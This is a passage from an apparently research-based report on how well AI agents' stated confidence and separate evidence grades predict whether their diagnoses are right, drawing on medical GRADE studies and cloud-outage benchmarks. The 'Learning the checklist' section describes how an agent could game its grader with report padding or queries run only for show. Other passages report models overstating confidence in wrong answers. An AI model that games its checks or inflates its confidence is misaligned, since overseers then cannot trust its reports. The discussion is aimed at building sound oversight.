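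Several differences could explain why final confidence did so much better here than in the software repairs. Li and colleagues asked the agent that did the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second copy that saw the finished change but not how the agent arrived at it. The tasks also differ. An agent that finds a headmaster who fits every clue has good grounds for confidence, but a software change can look right and still fail a test that the reviewer can't see. Coding alone doesn't seem to be the reason, given the command-line results. The model matters too. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a study of eight models judging their own performance as agents in physical environments, reports AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.93.

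A diagnostic agent could resemble either group. If it undoes a change and watches the errors stop, its conclusion resembles the headmaster who fits every clue. If it only reads logs and writes a plausible explanation, it is closer to the reviewer with a plausible repair.

An agent can also get a high AUROC by recognizing which questions are hard. Suppose it investigates one easy fault and one hard fault ten times each. It always states 90% confidence on the easy fault and is right nine times, and it always states 60% on the hard fault and is right once. The AUROC over all 20 investigations is 0.90, but it is 0.5 for each fault alone because the agent's stated confidence never varies within a fault. Hathidara therefore also compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks.

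### Search tools and code execution

Before the training experiments described earlier, Xuan and colleagues ran a pilot study on how tools affect overconfidence. They tested three versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one prompted to use a tool, and one trained to use it. The table gives each version's average confidence on questions that all three answered wrongly, so lower is better.

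| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (NQ) | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Facts from two sources (HotpotQA) | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics, 2024 | Running code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Competition mathematics, 2025 | Running code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| Mixed mathematics (MATH-500) | Running code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

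Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, and running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy search results and definite feedback from code. A search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, whereas a program can crash or produce an impossible number.

This matters for diagnosis because much of an agent's work is looking things up. At the ticket-booking site, the agent found an installation time, a rising memory graph and an old incident report. All three fitted its theory, but none tested it. Rolling back the release was more like running code, because it could have failed to stop the crashes. If the pattern holds for diagnostic agents, their stated confidence will be most inflated when they have gathered a lot of material without testing anything.

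But the evidence for that is thin. Search was tested only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so some of the difference may come from the subject. Log queries also fall somewhere between search and code, because a well-chosen query can contradict the agent's theory. And the model was still overconfident when it ran code, stating at least 87% confidence on average in answers that were wrong.

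### Hard questions and easy ones

The repairs and web questions were hard enough that the agents failed most of them, and difficulty strongly affects calibration. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from mid-2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick favorable results afterwards. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where accuracy was 59%. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

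The researchers varied difficulty without changing the subject by giving each model a person's sex and current age and asking it to predict the age at which that person would die. The model then stated the probability that its guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. The researchers took the real probability from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34% on average, and the real figure was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 81%, and the real figure was 92%. Stated confidence rose much less than the chance of being right.

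People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It may be partly a statistical artifact, because any noisy measure of accuracy will tend to be too high when accuracy is low and too low when accuracy is high. An overseer still has to deal with it, because companies are likely to need the most help with difficult and unfamiliar faults, where stated confidence is likely to be most exaggerated. A single correction fitted to a mixture of cases would also leave confidence too high on the hard ones and too low on the easy ones.

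On the lifespan questions, Michael and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length were considerably better calibrated than the others. The five reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the six other models. The correlation between stated and real probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest. But a life table makes it fairly obvious how hard each of these questions is, and the difficulty of a question is seldom obvious in an outage investigation.

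### A model's own answers

Models tend to trust an answer more when it appears as their own, but the size of this effect varies widely. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* measured it in six open models by asking for their confidence in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions. The stated percentage was 18 points higher on average for options that appeared as the model's own answer. With verbal labels from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points. The effect on the percentages ranged from about 2 points for the larger Llama model to 35 for the larger Qwen model.

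The models' calibration improved when the answer came from the user. But three of the four options are always wrong, so any general drop in confidence would improve calibration. The models may not have become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The trick may not carry over to stronger models either. In a smaller comparison on 25 repairs, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex's average confidence was 74% in its own changes and 51% in Gemini's. Gemini's was 72% in its own changes and 91% in GPT's. Both models were overconfident about their own and each other's changes, and GPT's lower estimates for Gemini's changes were no better calibrated than its estimates for its own. An overseer who pastes a diagnosis into a new conversation will probably get a different confidence estimate, but it may not be better calibrated.

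### Guessing by the newest models

The models in all these agent studies are at least several months old. For models from the second half of 2026, the best comparison comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm. Its benchmark, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), began with 6,000 factual questions from business, law, health, software and other fields. In October 2026, the firm removed the questions that had become too easy.

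Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which the model gives a wrong answer, instead of a partial answer or none, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, so these figures imply that Fable answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this share was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the earlier version of the test, down from 92% for its predecessor.

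Progress has therefore been fast but very uneven, and knowing more doesn't make a model guess less. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably knows far less than any of the others, has the next-lowest rate after the two Gemini models, at 8%. An overseer needs figures for the particular model behind an agent, because the general claim that "AI models are overconfident" could be badly wrong for that model.

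However, the benchmark measures whether a model answers, not what probability it states. It also tests memory, and a model that declines to guess a date may still rely too heavily on a suggestive log line.

### Medical questions and diagnoses

Only the medical studies involve tasks close to diagnosis. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 was right on 83% and stated 81% confidence on average, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.04. Mistral-7B, a small open model, was right on 50% and stated 99% confidence on average.

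The researchers then added warnings, the strongest of which said that the information might not be enough to diagnose with certainty. The models' confidence hardly changed, which the researchers count as a failure. That seems unfair, because the questions were the same and accuracy did not fall, so the models had no good reason to become less confident.

In their second test, which had more worrying results, they replaced the right answer to each question with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time. Its average confidence fell only to 69%, and its ECE rose to 0.60. It gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence on 19% of the questions, up from 3%. GPT-4o, an older model, did so on 43%. The test's design may partly explain the low rate of abstaining, because the questions did contain enough information and a model had no way to report that the right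 answer was missing, but high confidence in a wrong option is still a mistake.

An agent investigating a failure can easily leave the real cause off its list of possible explanations. If it considers a memory leak, a slow database and a bad configuration, but the cause is a failing network switch, every option on its list is wrong. Good calibration on past cases, where the cause was usually on the list, would not reveal this weakness.

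*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested models, including some from the GPT-6 family, on written patient cases and specialist exam questions. One model, Microsoft-Decision-1, had an AUROC of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.33, so the probabilities it gave its chosen answers were far too high but were usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Both figures come from those probabilities, not from the confidence the model reported separately.

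In both studies, the researchers supplied all the information in advance. Qiu and colleagues asked clinical agents for their confidence while testing separate evidence ratings. The other agent studies cover software repair, web research, mathematics and physical tasks, and none measures stated confidence in the cause of an outage or an accident. Applying their results to such cases is an extrapolation, but overconfidence on hard tasks is so widespread that it would be surprising if diagnosing these failures were an exception.

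### Uses for the number

Low confidence at the end of an investigation seems worth acting on. When the search agents that Li and colleagues tested finished with less than 80% confidence, 95% of their answers were wrong, but this cut-off caught only 46% of all wrong answers. A 90% cut-off caught 76% of them, and 88% of the answers below it were wrong.

High confidence was much less informative. About 62% of all answers were wrong, so these figures imply that roughly two thirds of the answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more were right. That is well above the 38% of all answers that were right, but not high enough to justify an expensive repair. The exact figures would differ for an agent with a different success rate.

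The simplest response to low final confidence is to run the investigation again. Li and colleagues compared this with having the agent stop to reflect whenever its confidence dropped below 80% during the search. In the restart method, an agent that finished with confidence below 90% started over with a warning that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, starting over gave more accurate answers with both models tested and on all three sets of questions.

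Stated confidence also takes only one run to obtain, while its main alternative, measuring consistency across runs, takes several. On the web questions, for two models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than any of ten measures of consistency across eight runs. On the expert questions, semantic entropy did better. For one model, its AUROC was 0.82, against 0.74 for stated confidence. An overseer who can run an agent only once therefore loses less by relying on stated confidence than one might expect.

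A well-calibrated confidence score can still be poor at separating right decisions from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, a 2026 study of GPT-4.1, compared two confidence signals on the same 554 decisions. The model's internal probabilities were 44 points too high on average, while the beliefs researchers elicited from it were only 1 point too high. Yet both separated right decisions from wrong ones about equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

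A single confidence number also doesn't show why an agent is unsure. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report their confidence in the next action separately from their uncertainty about whether the request was complete. Half of the tasks lacked a necessary detail. On household tasks, reporting the two separately improved the agents' decisions about when to ask for clarification by 73% over a single number. The score counts both unnecessary questions and missed ones.

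A diagnostic agent could similarly state how likely its explanation is and, separately, how much relevant evidence it could not get. At the booking site, the second figure might have drawn attention to the failed heap profile. But the agent would still be the source of that figure, and could be as overconfident about it as about the first.

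## How consistently evidence is rated and how well the ratings predict

Stated confidence often predicts outcomes poorly, but that favors outside grades only if the grades predict better. Medicine has used GRADE long enough for researchers to test it in much the same way. Grades also need a separate test of whether two people who rate the same evidence give it the same grade.

### Agreement between raters

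Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, applied GRADE to three of their own systematic reviews. Two experienced reviewers independently rated the evidence in each review, making 111 assessments. The table gives kappa except where one reviewer gave every item the same rating. Kappa can't be calculated in those cases, so the table gives the percentage of items on which the two reviewers agreed.

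| | Bronchiolitis | Rotator cuff tears | Pain after hip fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% agreed | 0.06 |
| Inconsistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Indirectness | 41% agreed | 100% agreed | 100% agreed |
| Imprecision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall certainty | 0.44 | 58% agreed | 0.18 |

The reviewers generally agreed best on inconsistency when they had an I² value to go by, with rough cut-offs of 20% and 50%. Imprecision caused the most trouble, because some comparisons had no pooled result and some fields of medicine have no accepted threshold for an important difference. For risk of bias, the reviewers did not know how to convert a cohort study's score from 0 to 9 into one of three levels. They also disagreed about what the lowest grade meant, because some reserved it for questions with no evidence.

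Most of these disagreements were about the rules rather than the studies, so clearer rules might remove many of them. Core GRADE now has raters choose a threshold first, and it suggests cut-offs for how much weight studies at high risk of bias can carry. Anyone who grades an agent's evidence will face similar questions, such as how many servers' memory graphs are enough.

Training seems to help a lot. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, asked 25 people to rate the evidence on 16 outcomes after two training exercises. Ten were students of research methods and fifteen belonged to the GRADE Working Group. Each person first recorded an overall impression and then rated the same evidence with GRADE. The reliability between two raters' impressions, where 1 is perfect, was 0.31 among the students and 0.27 among the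 Working Group members. For their GRADE ratings, it was 0.66 and 0.72 respectively.

This is good evidence that a structured list of questions makes raters more consistent, since even GRADE's experts barely agreed when they went by impression. But all the raters used GRADE second, when they already knew the material. Agreement can also rise because raters all apply the same mistaken rule. Several of GRADE's developers also helped write the paper.

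With four raters, reliability rose to 0.84 for students and 0.79 for Working Group members. It did not improve when pairs of raters agreed on a joint rating. An overseer who has several graders should therefore probably collect a separate rating from each instead of asking them to agree on one.

*Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) reports somewhat lower agreement among 13 professional reviewers, nearly half of whom had used GRADE in five or fewer reviews. Inter-rater reliability was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.68). This is an intraclass correlation, which penalizes a one-level disagreement less than a three-level one, so it is not strictly comparable with the kappas in the table.

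These raters all judged bodies of research, but agreement has also varied widely on suspected drug reactions, which are single events. If only one person grades each investigation, an overseer shouldn't give much weight to a one-level difference between two agents' grades.

### Whether highly rated estimates last

Raters could agree perfectly on grades that have no predictive value. Ideally, researchers would compare each grade with the treatment's true effect, but they can rarely determine that effect. Gartlehner and colleagues instead tested whether estimates stayed stable as new studies appeared.

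The researchers started with 50 bodies of evidence from 37 Cochrane reviews. Each body of evidence contained more than eight randomized trials and had been rated high-certainty in its review. The researchers pooled only the earliest trials, for example the first four and then the first six, to recreate what a reviewer would have seen at each point, which produced 160 snapshots. Two reviewers graded each snapshot without knowing the final result and settled any disagreements between themselves.

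A snapshot's estimate counted as stable if it matched the final one on statistical significance and was similar in size, which the researchers defined in three ways. In an earlier survey, 208 people who produce or use systematic reviews said how often they expected estimates with each grade to remain stable.

Between 71% and 76% of high-graded estimates were stable, depending on how stability was defined, while the experts had expected at least 86%. They had expected at most 33% of the lowest-graded estimates to be stable, but 54% were, even under the strictest definition. Only the moderate grade matched expectations under every definition. The C-index, which corresponds to AUROC here, was between 0.56 and 0.58, barely better than chance.

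The shortfall for the high grade is uncertain because only 17 snapshots received that grade. The 71% represents 12 of those 17, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 87%. The choice of sample may also have biased the result for the lowest grade. Gartlehner and colleagues took every snapshot from evidence that eventually earned a high rating, which excluded weak evidence that stayed weak. Estimates from the excluded evidence might have moved more, so leaving it out could make low grades look too strict.

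Later research avoided this kind of selection by using reviews that Cochrane had updated in the normal way. In *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024), Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues compared 150 Cochrane reviews with their later versions to check whether the main result kept the same direction and the same level of statistical significance.

| Original certainty rating | Reviews | Result kept direction and significance |
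|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

The high rating predicted lasting results well, but the other three ratings followed no clear order. These figures imply a C-index of about 0.60 across all four ratings. Without the high-certainty reviews, it drops to about 0.52, so the distinction between moderate, low and very low barely helped predict which results would last.

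The number of limitations that raters found was a slightly better predictor than the grade. Results stayed the same in 93% of reviews with no limitations, 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three. For the ticket-booking site, a count of the limitations would have kept information that the grade of "very low" lost.

The same team had reported a more favorable result in 2022. Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues' *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence* found that initial grades of low or very low had 2.1 times higher odds of changing than grades of moderate or high. On average, estimates of the treatment effect did not differ between reviews whose grade went up and those whose grade went down. The result shows that reviewers revise low grades more often, which is much less useful to a patient than knowing which estimates are wrong.

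How well the grades predict also depends on how researchers define a lasting result. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues went back to 150 pairs of Cochrane analyses in *What is the probability that higher vs lower quality of evidence* and measured how often the updated estimate was within 10% of the old one. That probability dropped by about 20% with each step down in grade. With a 5% margin, the order of the grades was less clear, but high-certainty estimates still stayed within the margin more often than the rest, at 53% against 25%.

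### Stability, truth and the C-index

An estimate can be stable but wrong. In the trials of compression stockings, the people who scored swelling knew which passengers had worn them. If every new trial were scored this way, the pooled result would hardly change and would stay wrong for the same reason.

An estimate can also be right and still count as unstable. Suppose the first few trials of a drug give a risk ratio of 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.03. Later trials leave the estimate at 0.80 but narrow the interval to between 0.70 and 0.91. The first estimate counts as unstable because the result has changed from not significant to significant.

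This second problem favors high grades. Raters mark evidence down for imprecision, and imprecise results are the most likely to gain or lose statistical significance when new data arrive. Part of the 93% may therefore reflect the size of the trials, which makes it weaker evidence that the ratings for bias or indirectness predict anything.

Search agents' final stated confidence achieved AUROCs much higher than GRADE's C-index, but this doesn't show that the agents' confidence is far better than medicine's grades. The AUROCs measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, while the C-index measures how well grades separated stable medical estimates from unstable ones. The agents' questions also ranged from manageable to nearly hopeless, which makes right and wrong answers easier to separate.

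GRADE's four levels also limit how high its C-index can go, because many pairs of estimates have the same grade and count as ties. If 86% of high-graded estimates had been stable, along with 71% of moderate ones, 60% of low ones and 33% of those with the lowest grade, the C-index would have been only about 0.66 with the same number of snapshots in each grade. These rates are all within the ranges that the surveyed experts expected. Rates near the middle of those ranges would have given about 0.75. GRADE would therefore have looked mediocre beside the search agents even if it had met the experts' expectations, though its actual result is poor even by that standard.

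### Grades as justified reliance

A defender of GRADE can answer that a grade rates how far the evidence justifies relying on a conclusion and was never meant as a forecast. The agent that blamed the online shop's database may have been right, but its evidence would still deserve a low grade.

This defense answers part of the criticism. The lowest grade can still be appropriate if 54% of the estimates that receive it prove stable, because acting on an estimate that holds up about half the time would often be rash. Under this defense, it is also unfair to call the grades poorly calibrated against percentages that GRADE never assigned to them.

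However, GRADE officially defines its ratings as claims about the truth. A "very low" rating means the true effect is probably very different from the estimate. The American version that Gartlehner and colleagues tested also defines a grade partly by how likely the findings are to remain stable. The experts in their survey read the grades as forecasts, and overseers of AI agents would probably do the same.

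It is hard to see why justified reliance matters if well-supported conclusions don't prove true more often than poorly supported ones. A low grade can be right even when the conclusion proves true, but over hundreds of cases, conclusions with high grades should prove true more often than those with low grades. Without evidence that a system's grades meet this test, an overseer has little reason to wait for another check.

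GRADE's top level seems to pass that test, at least when researchers judge it by stability, but its lower levels mostly don't. A grading system for agents might do better with only two levels, one for evidence that is good enough to act on and one for evidence that isn't, plus a list of the problems found. Software teams can also run a fairer test than medical researchers can, because they can often establish what caused an outage.

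### AI models as raters

Human experts are too slow and expensive to grade every investigation an agent carries out. AI models are the obvious alternative, and researchers have begun to test them on the judgments that GRADE requires.

One of these is the risk of bias in a single trial. RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for randomized trials, works like a decision tree. The assessor answers up to 22 questions, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. Fixed rules turn the answers into a rating for each of five domains, and the whole trial generally gets the rating of its worst domain. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on this process in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*.

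Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. It correctly answered or skipped 98.88% of the follow-up questions, given its own earlier answers, but only 45.13% of its assessments followed the rules all the way from those answers to the overall rating. Several open-weight models produced almost no assessments that did.

Most of Gemini's errors came from one domain, although Huang and colleagues describe this drop as errors compounding from step to step. For departures from the intended treatment, Gemini's rating matched what the rules gave for its own answers in only 58% of cases, compared with 88% to 99% in the other four domains. Multiplying the five rates gives about 47%, which accounts for nearly the whole drop.

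Some models agreed with the experts' ratings more often when a program applied Cochrane's rules to their answers to the detailed questions, instead of the model giving the domain rating itself. Agreement rose from 35% to 58% for Qwen3 32B and from 68% to 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but stayed at 55% for GPT 5.1. An automated grader for agents should probably work the same way, with the model answering narrow questions and ordinary code working out the grade.

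The benchmark also measures "blind guesses", in which a model gives the right rating but quotes the wrong passage from the trial report. These made up 32% to 48% of all predictions, but the rate depends on how closely the model's quotation has to match the experts'. For Gemini 3 Flash, it is 46.5% with a very strict requirement and 3.1% with a loose one. A firmer finding is that models gave the wrong rating in 19% to 40% of the cases where they quoted the right passage.

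### Sending disagreements to experts

A common way to combine models with human raters is to have two agents do the same work and call in a person when they differ. In *GUIDE*, Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) built such a system for updating medical guidelines and compared its ratings with those in guidelines from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. On 12 questions about eye disease, the system with experts matched 86% of the published certainty ratings, compared with 69% for a single agent working alone and based on the older model GPT-4.1.

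Part of that gap may come from removing the second agent as well as the experts. Percentage agreement can also overstate a rater's reliability. For example, if chance alone would produce 70% agreement, 86% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.53.

The agent working alone was especially poor at noticing what a trial report left out. To judge whether doctors could have known which treatment the next patient would get, a reviewer looks for details of how the researchers hid the allocation. The agent often rated this risk as low just because the report contained the word "sealed". The experts treated the missing details as a sign of possible bias.

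Experts who are called in only when the two agents disagree can't catch a mistake that both agents make. In the eye-disease test, 2% of the data the system extracted from trials were wrong. All of these errors were omitted numbers, and none triggered an alert. On 20 questions from other medical specialties, omissions rose to 19%.

Two agents can also agree almost perfectly on ratings that people disagree about. When the system helped to update a guideline on cataract surgery, its agents disagreed on only 6 of 291 ratings of evidence quality, and all 6 concerned indirectness. They never disagreed on imprecision, the domain where Hartling's reviewers agreed least. The agents had numerical criteria to follow, which improves consistency, but a badly chosen threshold would produce the same wrong rating every time.

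Deciding whether evidence applies to a particular case is hard for people as well. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an automated grader and three physicians used detailed checklists to mark one model's answers about 159 laboratory reports. Over 1,296 judgments, the grader's kappa against the physicians' majority was 0.86. Each physician was also compared with a reference based on the other two, and the average kappa was 0.81.

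The grader's kappa fell to 0.70 on whether the model had applied evidence correctly to the patient, and the individual physicians' ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. An automated grader may therefore be about as reliable as a doctor at checking answers against a list. But someone had already listed what a good answer to each case should contain. Nobody can write such a list for an outage whose cause is still unknown, so a grader would have to rely on general questions.

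### GRADE's own automation project

*AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, an official tool that the GRADE Working Group is building. The tool applies written decision rules for each domain. The developers drew these rules from official guidance, and a GRADE expert checked them. The tool's principles include transparency and human oversight. A first version is online, but the team is still evaluating its rules and interface and has not sought the Working Group's formal approval. The team plans to add generative AI later.

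Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's main developers, is working with another group on a tool for Core GRADE. Guyatt's *GRADE Meets AI* (2026) lists many things that a person must still specify or check, including the question, the threshold for rating certainty, the smallest difference that matters for each outcome, and how much of the evidence can come from high-risk studies before the rating drops. He wants the tool to justify all its key decisions so that a person can check them, and describes the goal as "AI facilitated rather than AI taking over".

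This caution seems right for agents too. Most items on Guyatt's list come before any rating and depend on what the decision is for. In an outage, someone has to decide whether the claim is that the new release caused the crashes or that a specific fault in it did, and how much recovery time is enough. If the agent under review makes those choices, it can pick the version of the claim that its evidence supports.

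### A rater that shares the agent's model

An automated grader may run on the same model as the agent it grades. If that model has no information that a restart can hide a memory leak, the agent may overlook the possibility and the grader won't catch the omission.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, work out how much this can matter. Let the agent and the grader each miss a share *p* of flaws, with a correlation *ρ* between their misses. The chance that both miss a flaw is then:

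chance that both miss = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Suppose the agent and the grader each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss the same 4% of all flaws. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 12%. The grader then overlooks 60% of the flaws that the agent overlooked, even though it catches 80% of flaws overall.

Adding more graders of the same kind soon stops helping much. Suppose they all miss the same 10% of flaws, and each independently misses 10% of the rest. One grader then misses 19% of all flaws and two together miss about 11%, but getting below 10% requires a different kind of grader that catches some of the flaws the others all miss.

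These correlations are illustrative, and Ghanem and Al-Bander also chose the values in their calculations rather than measuring them. A model from another company is probably better than a second copy of the agent's own model, but it may not be very independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes. The models from three companies that estimated the success of software repairs also made many of the same mistakes.

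People don't share a model's training data or software, but they find many of the same cases hard. In a classic experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. A human grader is still the best check on blind spots that come from the model. A company that can't afford to have people grade everything could have them regrade a random sample, including cases where the automated graders all agreed.

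The grader also needs records that the agent can't change. Ghanem and Al-Bander rank the agent's own account lowest on their evidence scale, below logs that its provider controls. A genuine record can still mislead if it is incomplete. In one set of web pages they discuss, 74 downloads had stopped at exactly the software's size limit, so each record was accurate for only the first part of the page. An agent's log query can also stop at a limit, so the grader should check whether it finished.

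### Learning the checklist

If an agent's developers reward it for good grades, it may learn to satisfy the grader without investigating any better. None of these experiments trained an agent this way, so the size of the problem is unknown. Some weaknesses it could exploit are already visible. For example, a grading agent that treats "sealed" as proof of a well-run trial could give a high grade to any report that includes the word.

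The length of an answer can also affect its rating. Zhao and colleagues asked two models to answer the same clinical questions briefly, normally or in detail, and scores rose with the length of the answer. For one model, the typical answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900. The model had no more information about the patient when it wrote at length, although a longer answer may well contain more useful material. An agent could similarly improve its grade by writing a fuller report on the same evidence.

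Reading the agent's tool calls instead of its report makes this harder, but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the booking site's grader lowers the rating when the agent looks only for confirming evidence. The agent could add a query about disk space, which nobody suspects, and pass the check without looking at traffic, the one alternative that mattered.

Some learning of this kind would improve the agent's investigations, for example if it starts checking traffic in every outage because graders keep asking about it. The risk is greatest for items that an agent can satisfy with words or with queries run only for show, and smallest for items that require a real test, such as putting a bad release back on one server.

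A team can keep grades out of the agent's training and vary some of the checks to reduce the risk that the agent learns to satisfy the checklist without becoming more accurate. This has probably happened if the agent's grades keep rising but its accuracy on faults planted in a test copy doesn't.

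## Tests of separate evidence ratings on diagnostic agents

Few researchers have rated the evidence for an AI diagnosis separately and then checked whether the rating predicts which diagnoses are right. An early test in 2023 used outages at a cloud provider. The most direct test, from November 2026, used hospital patients and hid the diagnosis from the model that rated the evidence.

### Past outages as evidence

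*PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimated how likely a model's explanation of a cloud outage was to be right. Each model read a description of the outage and some similar past outages, then proposed a cause. The models were not agents and ran no queries. GPT-4 was right 43% of the time, and two older models between 22% and 31% of the time.

GPT-4 then produced two scores for each proposed cause. For the first, the evidence score, it read the new outage's description and about 15 similar past outages with their known causes, but not the proposed cause. It wrote several short analyses, and after each one it was asked several times whether it had enough evidence to reason about the cause. The score is the share of yes answers, so 13 yeses out of 20 would give 0.65. For the second score, GPT-4 also read the proposed cause and rated how truthful and informative it was and how well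 the past outages supported it.

Zhang and colleagues combined the two scores into one probability, using the settings that gave the lowest ECE on 2,000 outages. They then tested the method on 3,000 other outages. The table compares its ECE with those of three simpler versions.

| Model that proposed the cause | Both scores, fitted | Rating of the cause alone, fitted | Both scores, not fitted | Rating of the cause alone, not fitted |
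|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.082 | 0.157 | 0.118 | 0.261 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, three past outages | 0.084 | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.327 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, more past outages | 0.053 | 0.156 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Text-DaVinci-003, three past outages | 0.081 | 0.219 | 0.132 | 0.459 |
| Text-DaVinci-003, more past outages | 0.072 | 0.189 | 0.176 | 0.395 |

Leaving out the evidence score made the fitted ECE between 1.9 and 2.9 times as large. The score may help partly by lowering confidence, since most of the proposed causes were wrong. But when the evidence score was low, GPT-4 rated wrong causes too high and right causes too low, and both errors were smaller when the score was high. The evidence score therefore seems to help indicate when to trust the other rating.

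These results concern calibration, not discrimination. A system that gave 43% to every cause GPT-4 proposed would also have had a very low ECE. GPT-4 itself judged which causes were correct, by comparing them with the recorded ones. A human check is somewhat reassuring, since people judged 86% of GPT-4's causes with a combined estimate of at least 80% to be clearly or very similar to the recorded cause. That is about twice GPT-4's overall success rate. The researchers did not compare their estimate with the proposing model's own stated confidence.

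The evidence in this test was also unusual because it consisted of precedents. A new kind of fault has no close precedent, so it would get a low evidence score even if its cause were clear from the logs.

More recent systems investigate the outage itself. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) has 754 cloud faults, each with a record of the evidence an agent needs to trace the failure. GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all of that evidence in 33.1% of cases on one system and 29.4% on another, a gap that accuracy alone would not show.

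Stated confidence can also hide missing evidence. During the development of *TriFleetRCA* (2026), another system for diagnosing cloud faults, one missing field left the model with no sign that a program had run out of memory. The model reported only that the program kept crashing, and its confidence was high both with and without the decisive evidence.

*ARGUS* (2026) sets the confidence label with a fixed rule instead of asking the model. The rule uses the share of the agent's tool calls that succeeded and the number of other sources, such as past incidents, that contributed. It doesn't check what those sources contain, so three documents about the wrong server count as much as three about the right one.

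### Rating the evidence with the diagnosis hidden

Qiu and colleagues rated the evidence itself. In most of their experiments, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, acted as the doctor. It questioned a simulated patient, requested the results of examinations, blood tests and scans from real hospital records, and then submitted a diagnosis. A model this small can run on a hospital's own computer, so patient records don't have to leave the building.

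When the doctor model was ready to submit, software removed its diagnosis and reasoning. A second copy of the model, called the reader, received only the patient's complaint and answers, the examination findings and the test results. It used a five-level scale, from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient", to rate whether this information was enough for a diagnosis. The researchers hid the diagnosis and reasoning so that a plausible explanation could not raise the rating without adding evidence.

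The reader wrote no text. The software took the probability that the model gave to each level and turned these into an evidence sufficiency score between 0 and 1:

score = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ = exp(*ℓ*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(*ℓ*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ)

The weights *w* for the five levels are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The number *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's logit for level *i*, the raw value used to calculate its probability. The term *b*ᵢ corrects for any bias the model has toward a level regardless of the case. It is the model's average logit for that level on three texts without medical content: an empty text, "N/A" and a marker for masked words.

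Subtracting logits has the same effect as dividing one set of probabilities by the other and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Level | Probability on texts without content | Probability on this case | Second divided by first | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not sufficient at all) | 10% | 5% | 0.5 | 11% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 0.5 | 11% |
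| 3 | 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 11% |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 1 | 22% |
| 5 (fully sufficient) | 20% | 40% | 2 | 44% |

The weighted sum is 0.69. Without the correction it would be 0.76, because this model favors level 4 whatever it reads.

On an empty record, the formula's ratios would all be close to 1, so each level would get about 20% and the score would still be about 0.5. The score can rank cases, but a value of 0.5 doesn't mean that the evidence is half sufficient or that the diagnosis has an even chance of being right. Qiu and colleagues also warn that one hospital's cut-off won't necessarily suit another.

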